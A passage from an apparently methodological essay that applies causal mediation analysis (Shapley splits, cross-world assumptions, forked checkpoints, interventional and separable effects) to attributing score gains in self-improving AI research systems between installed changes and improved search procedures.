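The parts sum to 0.20. They also show that only 0.06 of the gain was present on the day of installation, which neither order revealed. The natural direct effect of 0.10 includes another 0.04 that the *old* improver found later, using opportunities the new script created. If the reference is the old improver instead, the controlled direct effect becomes 0.10 and the reference interaction zero. The mediated interaction and the pure indirect effect stay the same.

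Reporting the interaction separately helps an engineer who needs to know whether two components must ship together. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that first activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work without the other, so their separate effects are zero and the whole effect is interaction. Dividing that effect between the drug and the proteins would hide the fact that the treatment needs both.

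The remaining option is to average over the orders. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) considers an analyst who has two runs of a forecast and replaces the inputs one at a time until the first run turns into the second. The contributions add up exactly to the gap between the runs, but a different sequence can materially change each one. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages each input's contribution over every possible sequence. With two components there are only two sequences:

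Artifact: (0.10 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.13

Improver: (0.10 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.07

These numbers describe a fair division, such as how to split a bonus between the team that wrote the script and the team that wrote the search code. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the whole. If the payoff is a combination of two others, the shares must combine in the same way. A component that never changes the payoff must receive nothing, and interchangeable components must receive equal shares.

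But the Shapley value is one of a family of averages that differ only in how much weight they give to each order. If the artifact-first order has weight w, the artifact receives 0.16 − 0.06w, which can be any value from 0.10 to 0.16. The requirement of equal treatment sets w = ½. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) describes the method as removing the arbitrariness that comes from ordering the replacements. The method does remove the need to pick one order, but it cannot make a component's contribution independent of what else is installed, because that dependence is a property of the system.

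A second system could score 0.40 with the old version, 0.53 with only the new artifact, 0.47 with only the new improver and 0.60 with both. It has no interaction, and its Shapley values are also 0.13 and 0.07. But installing only the new artifact adds 0.13 to this system and 0.10 to the original one. Someone who saw only the Shapley values could not tell the two systems apart, and would overestimate how much the script adds alone in the original system.

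The averages also depend on how finely the analyst divides the system. Suppose the new improver consists of new search code and a new acceptance rule, and neither helps without the other. The three components can now be added in six orders. The artifact adds 0.16 in the two orders where it comes after both parts of the new improver, and 0.10 in the other four. Its Shapley value falls from 0.13 to 0.12, although the programs are the same. Each extra component also doubles the number of systems to test, from four to eight here.

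Kawakami and Tian average differently when treatments vary continuously. They divide the change into tiny steps, split each step into a direct and an indirect part, and add up the parts. In their smoking example, this method assigns half of the effect to each route, in both directions. In the four-score example, the result would again be 0.13 and 0.07 if the script and the search code could change gradually, together at the same rate, and the scores between the corners followed the same pattern of interaction.

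But software usually changes in discrete releases. If a laboratory released the script in March and the search code in April, adding up the effects release by release would attribute 0.10 to each. If it had released the search code first, the same method would attribute 0.16 to the script. The release history can show how the gain arrived, but not what either component would contribute in another system.

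Reporting all four scores is safest, since readers can calculate every other quantity from them. Using only one order takes less work because it needs only one hybrid, but it can't measure the interaction separately. Percentages are useful only when the contributions have the same sign. If a new artifact adds 0.10 and a new improver then subtracts 0.04, the total gain is 0.06 and the artifact's share is 167%.

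### How the split changes with the budget

These numbers are all for a budget of ten rounds. Suppose the old improver adds 0.010 per round to the old artifact and 0.014 to the new one, while the new improver adds 0.014 to the old artifact and 0.024 to the new one. These rates reproduce the four scores at round ten and also give the split at other budgets.

| Further rounds | Total gain | Artifact first: artifact / improver | Improver first: artifact / improver |
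|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0 | 0.06 / 0 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.11 / 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.08 |

With no further rounds, the improver's contribution and the interaction are both zero, so the two orders agree. As the budget grows, the improver's share rises in both orders, but the gap between the orders also grows, from zero to 0.12 at round twenty. A longer audit therefore tests the improver more fairly, but it doesn't make the division any less ambiguous.

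The rates could not stay constant for long, because the fully modified system would then exceed a perfect score before round 27. An evaluator with enough resources should therefore report the four scores at several budgets.

An improver can raise the score at zero rounds if it also runs during the test. Some systems draft several solutions to each test problem, check them and submit the best one, and may use the improver's machinery to do so. Y(old, new) can then exceed Y(old, old). The evaluator can either forbid such search or give all four systems the same allowance for it, and should state which. A dual-role component, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tools, can also raise the score at zero rounds. That gain would occur even with test-time search switched off, so it should be attributed to the artifact.

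Effects in medical studies can also depend on time. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, studied a trial that assigned 9,340 patients with type 2 diabetes to the drug liraglutide or a placebo and followed them for up to five years. They define each effect as a difference in the probability of an event, such as death, by time t, so the estimate can change with the length of follow-up. The effect through one pathway also depends on whether the other pathways are set to their treated or untreated values, and they offer a Shapley version in which the separate effects add up to the total.

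### Keeping the improver fixed while it runs

The continuation budget also causes a problem when the improver can rewrite itself, because the hybrid with the new artifact and the old improver is supposed to keep the old improver throughout. Suppose the improver rewrites itself after five rounds and becomes identical to the new one. The hybrid then scores 0.36 + 5 × 0.014 + 5 × 0.024 = 0.55 instead of 0.50. If the other three scores stay the same, the natural direct effect rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and the natural indirect effect falls to 0.05. The analyst then attributes to the artifact a gain of 0.05 that came from the improver's rewrite.

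If the old improver makes the same discovery when it works on the old artifact, the control score rises too, from 0.40 to 0.42. The total effect becomes 0.18, of which 0.13 is direct and 0.05 indirect. The new improver is as productive as before, but its measured contribution has halved because the old one caught up. The comparison now measures the value of having the new improver five rounds early.

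Freezing the improver prevents this. The evaluator fixes the improver's code, prompts, model weights and acceptance rule at the declared date, and lets the improver edit only the artifact. With both improvers frozen, p refers to one procedure for the whole budget, and Y(o, p) measures what that procedure can do. The *improvement@k* measure in *Hyperagents* also uses a fixed meta agent.

Freezing the log of past experiments as well would leave an agent unable to learn from its latest failure, and it might propose the same change every round. An evaluator can instead fix the starting log and the rule for adding to it, then let each system write its own entries. Deng and colleagues do something similar with hypothetical patient histories, in which each transition, such as the one from good health to a first cardiovascular event, follows the risks of either the treated or the untreated group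 throughout. The rule that links a patient's history to the next risk stays fixed while the history grows.

Deng and colleagues also use this approach to examine which transition accounts for the drug's benefit. Giving untreated patients the treated group's risk of a first major cardiovascular event lowered their estimated deaths, while giving them only the treated group's risks of dying had no detectable effect. The analogous experiment on a research system would replace the procedure for one kind of step, such as proposing changes, and keep the procedure for accepting them.

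Freezing the improver has a drawback, because an improver may be valuable mainly for its ability to improve itself. Suppose the new improver, if allowed to modify itself, would raise its yield on the new artifact from 0.024 to 0.034 per round after five rounds, while the old improver would never make a useful change to itself. The fully modified system would then reach 0.36 + 5 × 0.024 + 5 × 0.034 = 0.65, and the natural indirect effect would be 0.15. A test with frozen improvers would give 0.10, leaving out the 0.05 that comes from recursive improvement.

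The unfrozen comparison is therefore legitimate, but it estimates the effect of starting with a given improver and letting it develop. A forecaster needs that estimate to predict what a laboratory's system will do over the next year. The frozen comparison is better for deciding whether the search procedure installed on a particular date improved on its predecessor. An evaluator who runs both can subtract one indirect effect from the other, which in this example gives a difference of 0.05, all of it from the new improver's later changes to itself.

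## The cross-world assumption and what copying a system changes

Hybrid systems are easy to build when one update includes both a new training script and new search code, because the old search code is still on disk. They are harder to build when the improver changes in response to the update. Suppose engineers install only a new script. The system runs for ten rounds, and then an outer loop like the one in Qu and Lu's experiment reads the results and rewrites the search code. Because the new script produces different results than the old one would have, the outer loop writes different search code. To find the script's natural direct effect, an evaluator needs the search code that the outer loop would have written under the old script, but a run with the new script never contains that code.

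The *handover* is the moment when the outer loop has finished writing and the continuation budget begins. P(old) is the improver a run would have at the handover without the modification, and P(new) is the improver it would have with it. Y is now the score of a single run, not an average. "New" covers everything outside the improver that the modification has changed by the handover, including later edits to the script. The natural direct effect is the average of Y(new, P(old)) − Y(old, P(old)).

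### An outcome from two worlds

Unmodified runs show which improvers develop without the modification. Modified runs show how the new script scores with various improvers. The standard method joins the two kinds of evidence in a formula:

average of Y(new, P(old)) = Σₚ (average score of modified runs with improver p) × (share of unmodified runs with improver p)

The usual justification for this step is the *cross-world assumption*:

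Y(new, p) ⊥ P(old), for every improver p

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Under the assumption, knowing which improver a run would have developed without the modification does not help predict how that run would score with the modification and a given improver p. The statisticians James Robins and Thomas Richardson named the assumption in 2010, because the two quantities it relates belong to worlds that cannot both happen to the same person.

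An invented example shows how it can fail. In half of a laboratory's runs, the training data contain many very long documents. The old script crashes on them, and the outer loop responds by writing a rule that splits long documents. In the other half of the runs, it writes no such rule. The new script doesn't crash, but it trains slowly on long documents, so the rule would help it too. With the new script, the runs would score as follows:

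| | With the splitting rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Many long documents | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Few long documents | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The hybrid gives each modified run the improver it would have had without the modification. Runs with many long documents get the rule and score 0.60, and the others score 0.48 without it, for an average of 0.54. The formula instead combines the two column averages in equal parts, which gives 0.51. If unmodified runs average 0.40, the true direct effect is 0.14, but the formula gives 0.11. An analyst who had recorded the document lengths could correct this error by applying the formula separately to each kind of run, but can't do the same for common causes that nobody recorded.

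The cross-world assumption can fail even in a randomized trial, because we never observe what a treated patient's mediator would have been without treatment. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, explains that an experimenter could enforce the assumption only by randomizing the mediator too, which would hide the treatment's effect on the mediator. A trial of this kind also can't prove the assumption false.

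Combining a trial that randomizes the treatment with one that randomizes both the treatment and the mediator doesn't solve the problem either. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) gives an example with two equally common types of people, in which the treatment changes everyone's outcome from 0 to 1 through the mediator. The combined trials give an indirect effect of zero because opposite patterns in the two types cancel out. The trials provide every average in the formula, but not which mediator value each person would have.

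The cross-world assumption is sufficient but not necessary. If the new script adds the same amount to a run's score whichever improver the run has, the evaluator doesn't need to know which improver the run would have had. This must be true of each run, not just on average.

The cross-world assumption can fail even when the treatment doesn't change any common cause of the mediator and the outcome, though analysts often treat that condition as sufficient. Andrews and Didelez show this with an example in which the treatment is knee replacement surgery, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a genetic marker that damages knee joints and so slows walking in people who don't have surgery. The marker can't harm an artificial joint, so it doesn't have this effect in people who have surgery, but it slows their healing and causes scarring, which lowers their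 quality of life.

Among people without surgery, the marker affects quality of life only through walking speed, and among people with surgery, it doesn't affect walking speed. An analyst who examines either group therefore finds no confounding between walking speed and quality of life. But the marker links a person's walking speed without surgery to the same person's quality of life after surgery, and the cross-world assumption rules out that link.

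Andrews and Didelez then simulated this situation with 327,680 combinations of effect sizes. When the outcome was a simple yes or no, the formula's error in the direct effect reached 0.04 in either direction. In one case the true effect was −0.055, about three times the formula's estimate of −0.017. For a continuous outcome, the error reached about three times the outcome's residual standard deviation. Deliberately implausible settings raised the error for a yes-or-no outcome further, to 0.18 according to their text and 0.10 according to their table of results. The large errors occurred when the marker strongly changed how much walking speed mattered after surgery. The splitting rule has the same feature, since it adds 0.14 in runs with many long documents and only 0.02 in the others. The formula would be right if the rule added the same amount in both.

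### Forking the system

Robins and Greenland described the experiment that could check the assumption in people. The experimenter would observe a person with the treatment, return everything to how it was beforehand, and then observe the same person without the treatment. With people this is rarely possible. With software, an engineer can often come close by copying the system before the modification:

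1. Save a complete checkpoint of the system just before the modification.
2. Start two copies from the checkpoint, install the modification in one, and run both to the handover.
3. Save the improver from each copy.
4. Duplicate both copies. Let one duplicate of each continue with its own improver, and install the other copy's improver in the second duplicate. Freeze the improvers, run all four systems for the continuation budget, and audit them with the same grader.

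The unmodified copy's improver is P(old) for this checkpoint. Once an engineer installs it in the modified copy, that system's audited score is Y(new, P(old)). The evaluator measures this score directly, so the analysis does not need the mediation formula or its cross-world independence assumption. The transplant is a well-defined intervention that produces this outcome, whereas critics of natural effects object that no such intervention on a person could.

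No published study appears to have set out this procedure for a self-modifying research system. The closest match is the *crossover design* of Imai and colleagues, which they developed for human subjects. Each subject goes through both the treatment and control conditions, in random order. In the first period, the experimenter records the mediator and the outcome. In the second, the experimenter switches the subject to the other condition but sets the mediator to its first-period value. Subjects who start untreated thus provide the outcome under treatment with the mediator at its untreated value, and those who start treated provide the outcome under control with the mediator at its treated value.

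The design relies on two assumptions. *Consistency* means that setting the mediator to a value has the same effect on the outcome as the mediator reaching that value by itself. *No carry-over* means that the first period leaves nothing behind that affects the average outcome in the second. This could fail if, for example, a subject judges the second condition by comparison with the first. If both assumptions fail, the second period adds no relevant information.

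Researchers often hope that randomizing the order of conditions will cancel carry-over, but *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) calls this assumption "often overly optimistic". Forking deals with carry-over more directly, because the two copies run side by side from the same checkpoint and neither has been through the other's condition. Consistency remains a problem, because the engineer still has to take an improver out of one system and make it work in another.

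### What has to be true of the copies

The fork works only if the checkpoint contains the system's whole state. Besides the script and the search code, the state includes logs, archives of earlier versions, model weights, the optimizer's running statistics, cached results and unfinished jobs. Some of it may be stored on other companies' computers. For example, if a hosted language model's conversation history is stored by its provider, copying only the local files produces a system that either lacks that history or writes to the same one as the original.

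An engineer can test for missing state by forking the system without modifying either copy. If both copies use the same random draws, they should do the same thing at every step, and the first step at which they differ helps locate whatever the engineer failed to copy or control. If they use different draws, their scores should agree on average over many forks, but this test is weaker because noise can obscure a small difference.

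The transplant itself must also not change how the improver behaves. The improver may still propose different changes, since it now has a different script to work on, and its response to that script is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose the search code edits the batch size by looking for a particular line, and it fails because the new script has moved that line. The same failure would occur if an engineer installed the new script without updating the search code, so it belongs in the direct effect. If the search code instead fails because the engineer forgot to copy a library, the failure is an artifact of the experiment. Qu and Lu's system restored the old search code when a library was missing. If a transplant failed in that way, the evaluator could mistake it for a hybrid in which the improver makes no difference.

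A sham transplant catches some of these faults. The engineer removes a copy's improver, saves it, reinstalls it in the same copy, and compares the result with a copy left alone. This tests consistency only for saving and loading, so it cannot show that the improver also works properly beside the other version's files. Imai and colleagues suggest a related check, in which some subjects go through the second period without manipulation of the mediator, but it tests for carry-over and not necessarily for consistency.

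A research loop depends on chance in the order of its training data, the starting weights of its models and the text that its language model generates. An engineer must therefore decide whether to give the two copies independent random draws or the same ones.

When forks from the same checkpoint use independent random draws, the cross-world assumption holds by construction, because chance events in one copy cannot predict what happens in the other. Any common cause already present in the checkpoint, such as the share of long documents, affects both copies equally, so the transplant preserves it. But the transplant pairs a modified run with the improver from an unmodified run that had different random draws. The average result therefore shows what happens when a modified run receives *an* improver that could have developed from this checkpoint without the modification.

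Reusing the random draws comes closer to showing what *this* run would have done, but it is harder. If the new script uses one extra random number in the first round, every later draw shifts by one place, and the copies no longer share randomness in any useful sense. The engineer has to tie each draw to an event, such as setting the data order in round seven, instead of letting both programs read from one long list. Even then, a hosted language model may not let users control its sampling, and once the two copies send it different prompts, it isn't clear what using the same draws would mean.

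Finally, the copies must run under the same outside conditions and must not affect each other. A provider might update its language model while one copy is running, or both copies might use the same web service and slow each other down. Running them at the same time on separate, identical machines prevents most of these problems. If they run a month apart, the comparison has the same weakness as a before-and-after comparison, because other things may have changed in between. If the system ordinarily shares an archive with other agents, each copy needs its own duplicate of the archive, or one copy will be able to use the other's discoveries.

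### When the modification changes the log

Many research systems keep a log of experience. Suppose the outer loop reads the log when it writes search code, and the system also reads it while solving the audit problems. The modification changes what goes into the log, which is then a common cause of the improver and the score. The HIV data that Miles analyses have the same structure. A drug regimen can cause toxic side effects, which affect both whether patients keep taking the drugs and whether the treatment fails.

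An analyst can handle most confounders by comparing runs that have the same value of the confounder, but this doesn't work for the log, because the hybrid system's score depends on two logs with different contents. The hybrid system has the log that the modification produced, but it runs search code that the outer loop wrote after reading the log from the unmodified run. In full, its score is Y(new, L(new), P(old, L(old))), where L is the log and P is now the search code alone.

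Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a *recanting witness* because, like a witness who changes their story, it would have to take one value along one route and a different value along another. Their example is the HIV drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia. Doctors treat pneumonia with antibiotics, and both the illness and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia would have to affect survival directly as if the patient had received AZT, and affect the use of antibiotics as if the patient had not. AZT also causes headaches, which patients treat with painkillers, but headaches don't create this problem because they affect survival only through the painkillers.

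Avin and colleagues prove that when there is a recanting witness, even the complete results of every ordinary experiment do not, in general, determine the effect. Linear models are an exception because the treatment shifts the confounder by the same amount for everyone. The proof uses two small models, which translate easily into research systems. In both, the log may or may not contain a warning about a faulty data file. The outer loop adds a check for faulty files to the search code if and only if it finds the warning. A run always passes the audit if it has the warning, the check or both, and otherwise passes half the time. Each run is randomly one of three equally likely kinds.

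| Kind of run | System A: warning without → with the modification | System B: warning without → with the modification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | absent → present | present → present |
| 2 | present → absent | present → absent |
| 3 | present → absent | absent → absent |

In both systems, the warning appears in two-thirds of unmodified runs and one-third of modified runs. Out of 18 runs, 15 pass without the modification and 12 pass with it. An experimenter who also edited the logs or the search code by hand would still get the same results from both systems.

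The hybrids differ between the two systems, though. In System A, every run has the warning in exactly one of its two logs. A modified run with the old search code therefore always has either the warning or the check, and all 18 pass. In System B, the third kind of run has neither, so only 15 of the 18 pass. The total effect of the modification is a loss of three passes in both systems. In System A, this consists of a direct gain of three and an indirect loss of six, while in System B the whole loss is indirect. An evaluator cannot determine which system they have from ordinary logs, however many runs the logs cover.

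An evaluator can test the cross-world assumption by forking the system and reusing the same draws in both copies. Both copies are then the same kind of run, so the evaluator sees both logs, installs the saved search code beside the new log, and counts 18 passes in one system and 15 in the other. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns experiments that show each run in only one version.

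With independent draws, the two copies may be different kinds of run, and 16 of 18 hybrids pass in both systems. That is the correct result for an improver from *some* unmodified run, but it is the same for A and B, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If the checkpoint already determined the kind of run, the copies would share it and either method would work. Forking just before the modification therefore leaves less to chance, as does keeping the interval between the modification and the handover short.

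An analyst could avoid this problem by counting the log as part of the improver, so that it moves with the search code. But the script could then cause the same problem, because the outer loop reads it at the handover, the final score depends on it, and the modification has changed it. For the transplant, the engineer needs to know which files move and which stay.

Keeping the new log beside the old search code can also break consistency. The modified copy's log may record that the outer loop added a tabu list, while the transplanted search code has no such list. An agent that reads the log might start restoring the missing code in its first rounds, and the hybrid would gradually acquire part of the new improver. Freezing the search code prevents this repair, but the agent could still waste rounds attempting it.

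### Drawing the improver from a distribution

Some evaluators have records of many runs but cannot fork any of them. They can instead estimate *interventional effects*, which replace the improver that a particular run would have had with one drawn at random from the improvers that develop in similar runs. An evaluator could store improvers from unmodified runs, pick one for each modified run, and average the scores. In the simplest case this requires no cross-world assumption, and it still works when the modification changes the log. A fork with independent draws estimates the same kind of effect, but counts only runs from the same checkpoint as similar.

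One drawback is that the effects need not add up to the total effect. In the example with the warning, an unmodified run's search code matches its own log, so a run without the warning also lacks the check. Drawing the search code from another unmodified run breaks this match and sometimes supplies the missing check, so 17 of 18 unmodified runs pass instead of 15. The same exchange among modified runs raises the number from 12 to 14. The direct effect is then 16 − 17 = −1 and the indirect effect is 14 − 16 = −2.

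These sum to the correct total of −3 only because the exchange adds two passes on both sides. If the modification instead put the warning in every log, all 18 modified runs would pass with any search code. The total effect would then be 18 − 15 = 3, but the interventional effects would sum to 18 − 17 = 1. Even when the sum is correct, the individual effects can mislead, since the direct effect in System A is +3 by the natural definition and −1 by the interventional one.

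Miles raises a more serious problem. He argues that a measure of an indirect effect should be zero if no individual has one, and proves that interventional effects can fail this test. Suppose half of all runs get stuck, after which no search code can help them, and the modification leads the outer loop to write a tabu list only in these runs. The other half would pass the audit only with a tabu list, but their outer loop never writes one, with or without the modification. The modification therefore doesn't help any run through the improver. But half of the improvers from modified runs contain a tabu list, and none of those from unmodified runs do. If the evaluator gives each run an improver drawn at random from the modified runs, half of the runs that aren't stuck receive the list and pass. The interventional indirect effect is ½ × ½ = ¼, and Miles shows that it can come arbitrarily close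 to this value in either direction when the true effect is zero for everyone.

The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated this kind of case and thought it would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", since the treatment would have to change the mediator only in people for whom the mediator doesn't matter. Such complete separation seems unlikely in a research loop, but partial separation is easier to imagine. For instance, an outer loop might rewrite search code mainly when progress stalls, and progress sometimes stalls because there is nothing left to find. Miles also shows that ruling out complete separation would make the measure zero whenever no individual has an indirect effect, but the measure could still have the wrong sign when everyone's indirect effect points the same way.

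Interventional effects remain useful for decisions. Miles interprets his HIV estimate as the change in treatment failure if doctors assigned every patient one drug regimen and then forced adherence to follow one distribution instead of another. A laboratory that plans to equip all its modified systems with improvers from a common store would want to know how those systems score on average. But it couldn't conclude from that average that the modification improved any particular system by changing its improver.

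### Splitting the modification

*Separable effects*, which Robins and Richardson proposed, avoid transplants by dividing the modification into two parts. One part affects the outcome only through the mediator, and the other affects it only by other routes. The separable direct effect is the gain from installing the second part without the first. Breum and colleagues note that researchers could in principle test the assumptions in a future four-arm trial, in which patients receive neither part, either part alone, or both.

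This usually requires a new compound that may not exist when the treatment is a drug, but software may need only two separate commits, one with the new training script and one with a patch to the search code.

Each part must affect the score only by its own route, which is difficult to ensure. A new script might leave the search code unchanged when it is installed, but it changes the results, which change the log, which changes the search code that the outer loop writes later. The engineer could try to divide the script further, into the training procedure and the reports that the outer loop reads. But a better training procedure changes the numbers in those reports, even if their format stays the same.

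Breum and colleagues set out three ways to handle a confounder that the treatment affects. For a research system, the analyst can assign changes in the log to the improver part of the modification, to the artifact part, or to a separate third part. If the changes belong to the improver part, the indirect effect includes the log's contribution during the audit that doesn't pass through the search code. If they belong to the artifact part, the indirect effect excludes the contribution of search code improvements caused by improvements in the log. With three parts, the analyst reports the log's contribution separately, including what passes through the search code.

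None of these choices isolates the full effect of the modification through the search code alone. For this reason, *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) argues that separable effects lose their mediation interpretation when such a confounder is present, and that dividing the treatment differently changes the original causal question. This may not matter to an engineer who only has to decide which commits to install.

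Some modifications cannot be installed in parts. For example, a laboratory might retrain a single language model that both solves the tasks and writes the search code. It could still use the old model for one job and the new model for the other if the software makes a separate call for each job. If a single call does both, the engineer cannot transplant the improver or split the update, and may only be able to estimate a range of possible effects.

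## What the records of a single run can and cannot show

An evaluator who arrives after a run has ended can't fork it or transplant its improver. They have only a record of the scores, the successive versions of the script and the search code, and the times at which these changed. A formula exists for dividing a gain between installed changes and a better improvement process using this record alone, but it depends on conditions that research loops tend to break.

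### The conditions behind the mediation formula

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that ordinary records are enough under an assumption they call *sequential ignorability*. For a research system, let T be "new" for runs that received the modification and "old" for runs that did not. Let X be whatever the analyst recorded about a run before that point, such as its starting score or the length of its training documents. As before, P(t) is the improver that a run has at the handover under version t, and Y(o, p) is its audited score with version o and improver p. The assumption has two parts:

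{Y(o, p), P(t)} ⊥ T, given X

Y(o, p) ⊥ P(t), given T = t and X

Both must hold for every improver p, and for o and t equal to either "old" or "new".

The upper line, the *modification condition*, means that among runs with the same X, those with the modification had the same prospects as those without it. The lower line, the *improver condition*, means that among runs with the same X and the same modification status, the improver was as good as randomly assigned. Knowing which improver a run developed then doesn't help predict how the run would score with any particular improver. Because o and t can differ, the improver condition includes the cross-world assumption.

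The theorem also requires *overlap*. At every value of X, some runs must have the modification and some must not, and every improver must have a chance of appearing in both groups. Given all this, the average score of the hybrid system is

average of Y(new, P(old)) = Σₓ Σₚ (average score of modified runs with improver p and features x) × (share of unmodified runs with features x that have improver p) × (share of all runs with features x)

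This is the same mediation formula as before, applied separately to each kind of run and then averaged.

Suppose an analyst has records of 200 runs with the same X, and a coin flip gave the modification to half of them. In some runs, the outer loop later added a tabu list to the search code. The numbers are invented:

| | Share with a tabu list | Average score with it | Average score without it |
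|---|---|---|---|
| Modified runs | 70% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Unmodified runs | 20% | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The modified runs average 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.570, and the unmodified runs average 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.432, so the total effect is 0.138. The formula for the hybrid weights the modified runs' scores by how often each improver occurs in the unmodified runs, which gives 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.520. The natural direct effect is 0.520 − 0.432 = 0.088, and the natural indirect effect is 0.570 − 0.520 = 0.050. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a shortcut for two-valued mediators. The modification makes the tabu list 50 percentage points more common, and modified runs score 0.10 higher with a list than without one, so the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

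The coin flip guarantees the modification condition but not the improver condition, because nobody randomized which runs would get a tabu list. Randomizing whether a system may modify itself at all doesn't guarantee the improver condition either. Once a system has permission, its own history determines which improver it ends up with. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*, conclude that analysts have to rely on expert knowledge of the mechanism to justify the improver condition.

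The table could look the same if the tabu list were useless. Suppose some runs had easy training data, but nobody recorded which ones, and modified runs score 0.66 on easy data and 0.46 on hard data regardless of their search code. Suppose also that the outer loop writes a tabu list mostly when a run is going well, so that 49 of the 70 modified runs with a list have easy data, compared with 6 of the 30 without one. The averages are then 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.60 with the list and 0.2 × 0.66 + 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.50 without it. The true indirect effect is zero, but the formula gives 0.05.

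Adding the difficulty of the data to X would correct the error. The same remedy fails for the log, because the modification changes it.

### How confounding enters a run

Research loops create this kind of confounding in normal operation, by choosing when to rewrite the search code and which rewrites to keep. If a loop keeps a rewrite only when scores then rise, the new search code will remain mainly in runs whose scores were rising anyway. Comparing these runs with those that reversed a rewrite therefore overstates the rewrite's effect.

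Systems that explore several branches at once add another common cause. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is more likely to build on agents with high scores. A promising branch therefore gets more compute, more attempts at improvement and more rewrites. The newest improvers end up in the most promising branches, where the extra compute would have raised scores even with the old improver.

Usually, though, people intervene because a run has stalled. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full record of a run with many such interventions. The system entered the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest to predict how unfamiliar human cell lines respond when experimenters suppress particular genes. The official grader accepted only two entries a day, so the agents tested most of their ideas on a *proxy*,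 a local imitation of the grader. Over 34 days they ran 4,550 local experiments and submitted 47 entries, and the official score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342.

Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the large steps followed an improvement in the means of improvement, such as a better proxy, rather than just a new model. In mediation terms, they claim that much of the gain was indirect. But people originated most of those changes. Human developers wrote both major updates of the search software. The researcher in charge sent 178 messages steering the work, 42 of them about changes to the software that ran the research. The agents designed and built the new proxies themselves, usually after a person had set a goal or pointed out a problem.

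Each stall in the first two weeks ended with one of these interventions, a repair to the proxy. In one case, the researcher noticed that one of the six official metrics had always been zero. The grader scored any error above a fixed threshold as zero, so the search had no signal of whether a change had made the error larger or smaller. The system then added the raw error to its objectives, and soon afterwards made its largest single step, of 0.0448.

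That explanation is plausible, but the timing can't prove it. A search can stall through bad luck and recover without help, and a before-and-after comparison would then overstate the effect of the repair. A comparison between runs could have the opposite bias. If people repair only the runs that are really stuck, the repaired improvers will be concentrated in runs with poor prospects, and even a good repair may look harmful.

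Changes also tended to happen at the same time. On Day 21, after five entries in a row fell slightly short of the record, an update let the agents work without waiting for one another. On the same day, the researcher made it a rule to use both daily submissions, and the system began launching new runs without human approval. New records then came almost daily. A search was running 76% of the time before the update and 96% after it, but Wang and colleagues attribute part of this increase to other changes from the same period. They also switched the underlying language model eight times. These switches coincided with changes in the software version and the stage of the research, and they could not detect any effect of the model on the score.

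The records do support a narrower conclusion, because anyone can rerun a proxy on an old candidate. On Day 16, an entry gained 0.0115 on the official score but lost 0.010 on the proxy then in use. The system found that the scores disagreed because the proxy's cell data were much less noisy than the official data. After it discarded some of the data to match the official noise level, the proxy ranked four earlier entries in their official order. The old proxy would therefore have favored rejecting a change that helped. Hidden common causes don't threaten this finding, because it compares two scorings of the same candidate. But the finding covers only one decision. If the system had kept the old proxy, the agents would have run different experiments afterward, and there is no record of those.

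### One improver for every state

Even a perfect record of a run with no hidden causes may not determine the improver's effect. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove this for loops that change their artifact and their improver together. They define the *state* s as everything in the system except the improver, including whatever part of the system's history determines the improver. Let g(s, p) be the expected audited gain when improver p works from state s on a fixed budget. The improver's effect is then g(s, p′) − g(s, p), the advantage of p′ over p from the same state.

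Suppose the state determines the improver, so that a system in state s always has improver φ(s). The proof uses a second system in which every improver, when placed in state s, behaves as φ(s) does. In every situation an ordinary run can reach, the two systems have the same probabilities for the next state and the next gain. They therefore produce the same distribution of records, over any number of rounds and runs. Exchanging the improver would change nothing in the second system but might change a great deal in the original, and the records can't be used to tell which system produced them.

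Chen and colleagues give an example with two states, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 on average from A and 0.8 from B. If an earlier improver happens to work from A and a later one from B, the later improver appears to be better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. The top row of this table shows their example, and the other rows are invented alternatives:

| Explanation | Earlier improver from A | Later improver from A | Earlier improver from B | Later improver from B |
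|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the state matters | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the improver matters | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The later improver is worse | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The run yields only the outer two columns, which are the same in every row. If the four combinations are arranged in a square, with states down the side and improvers along the top, the combinations in those columns lie on the diagonal, so Chen and colleagues call this limitation the diagonal problem. Matching the systems on their scores doesn't help, because A and B have the same score and state B might still be a script with one serious fault that any competent agent would fix.

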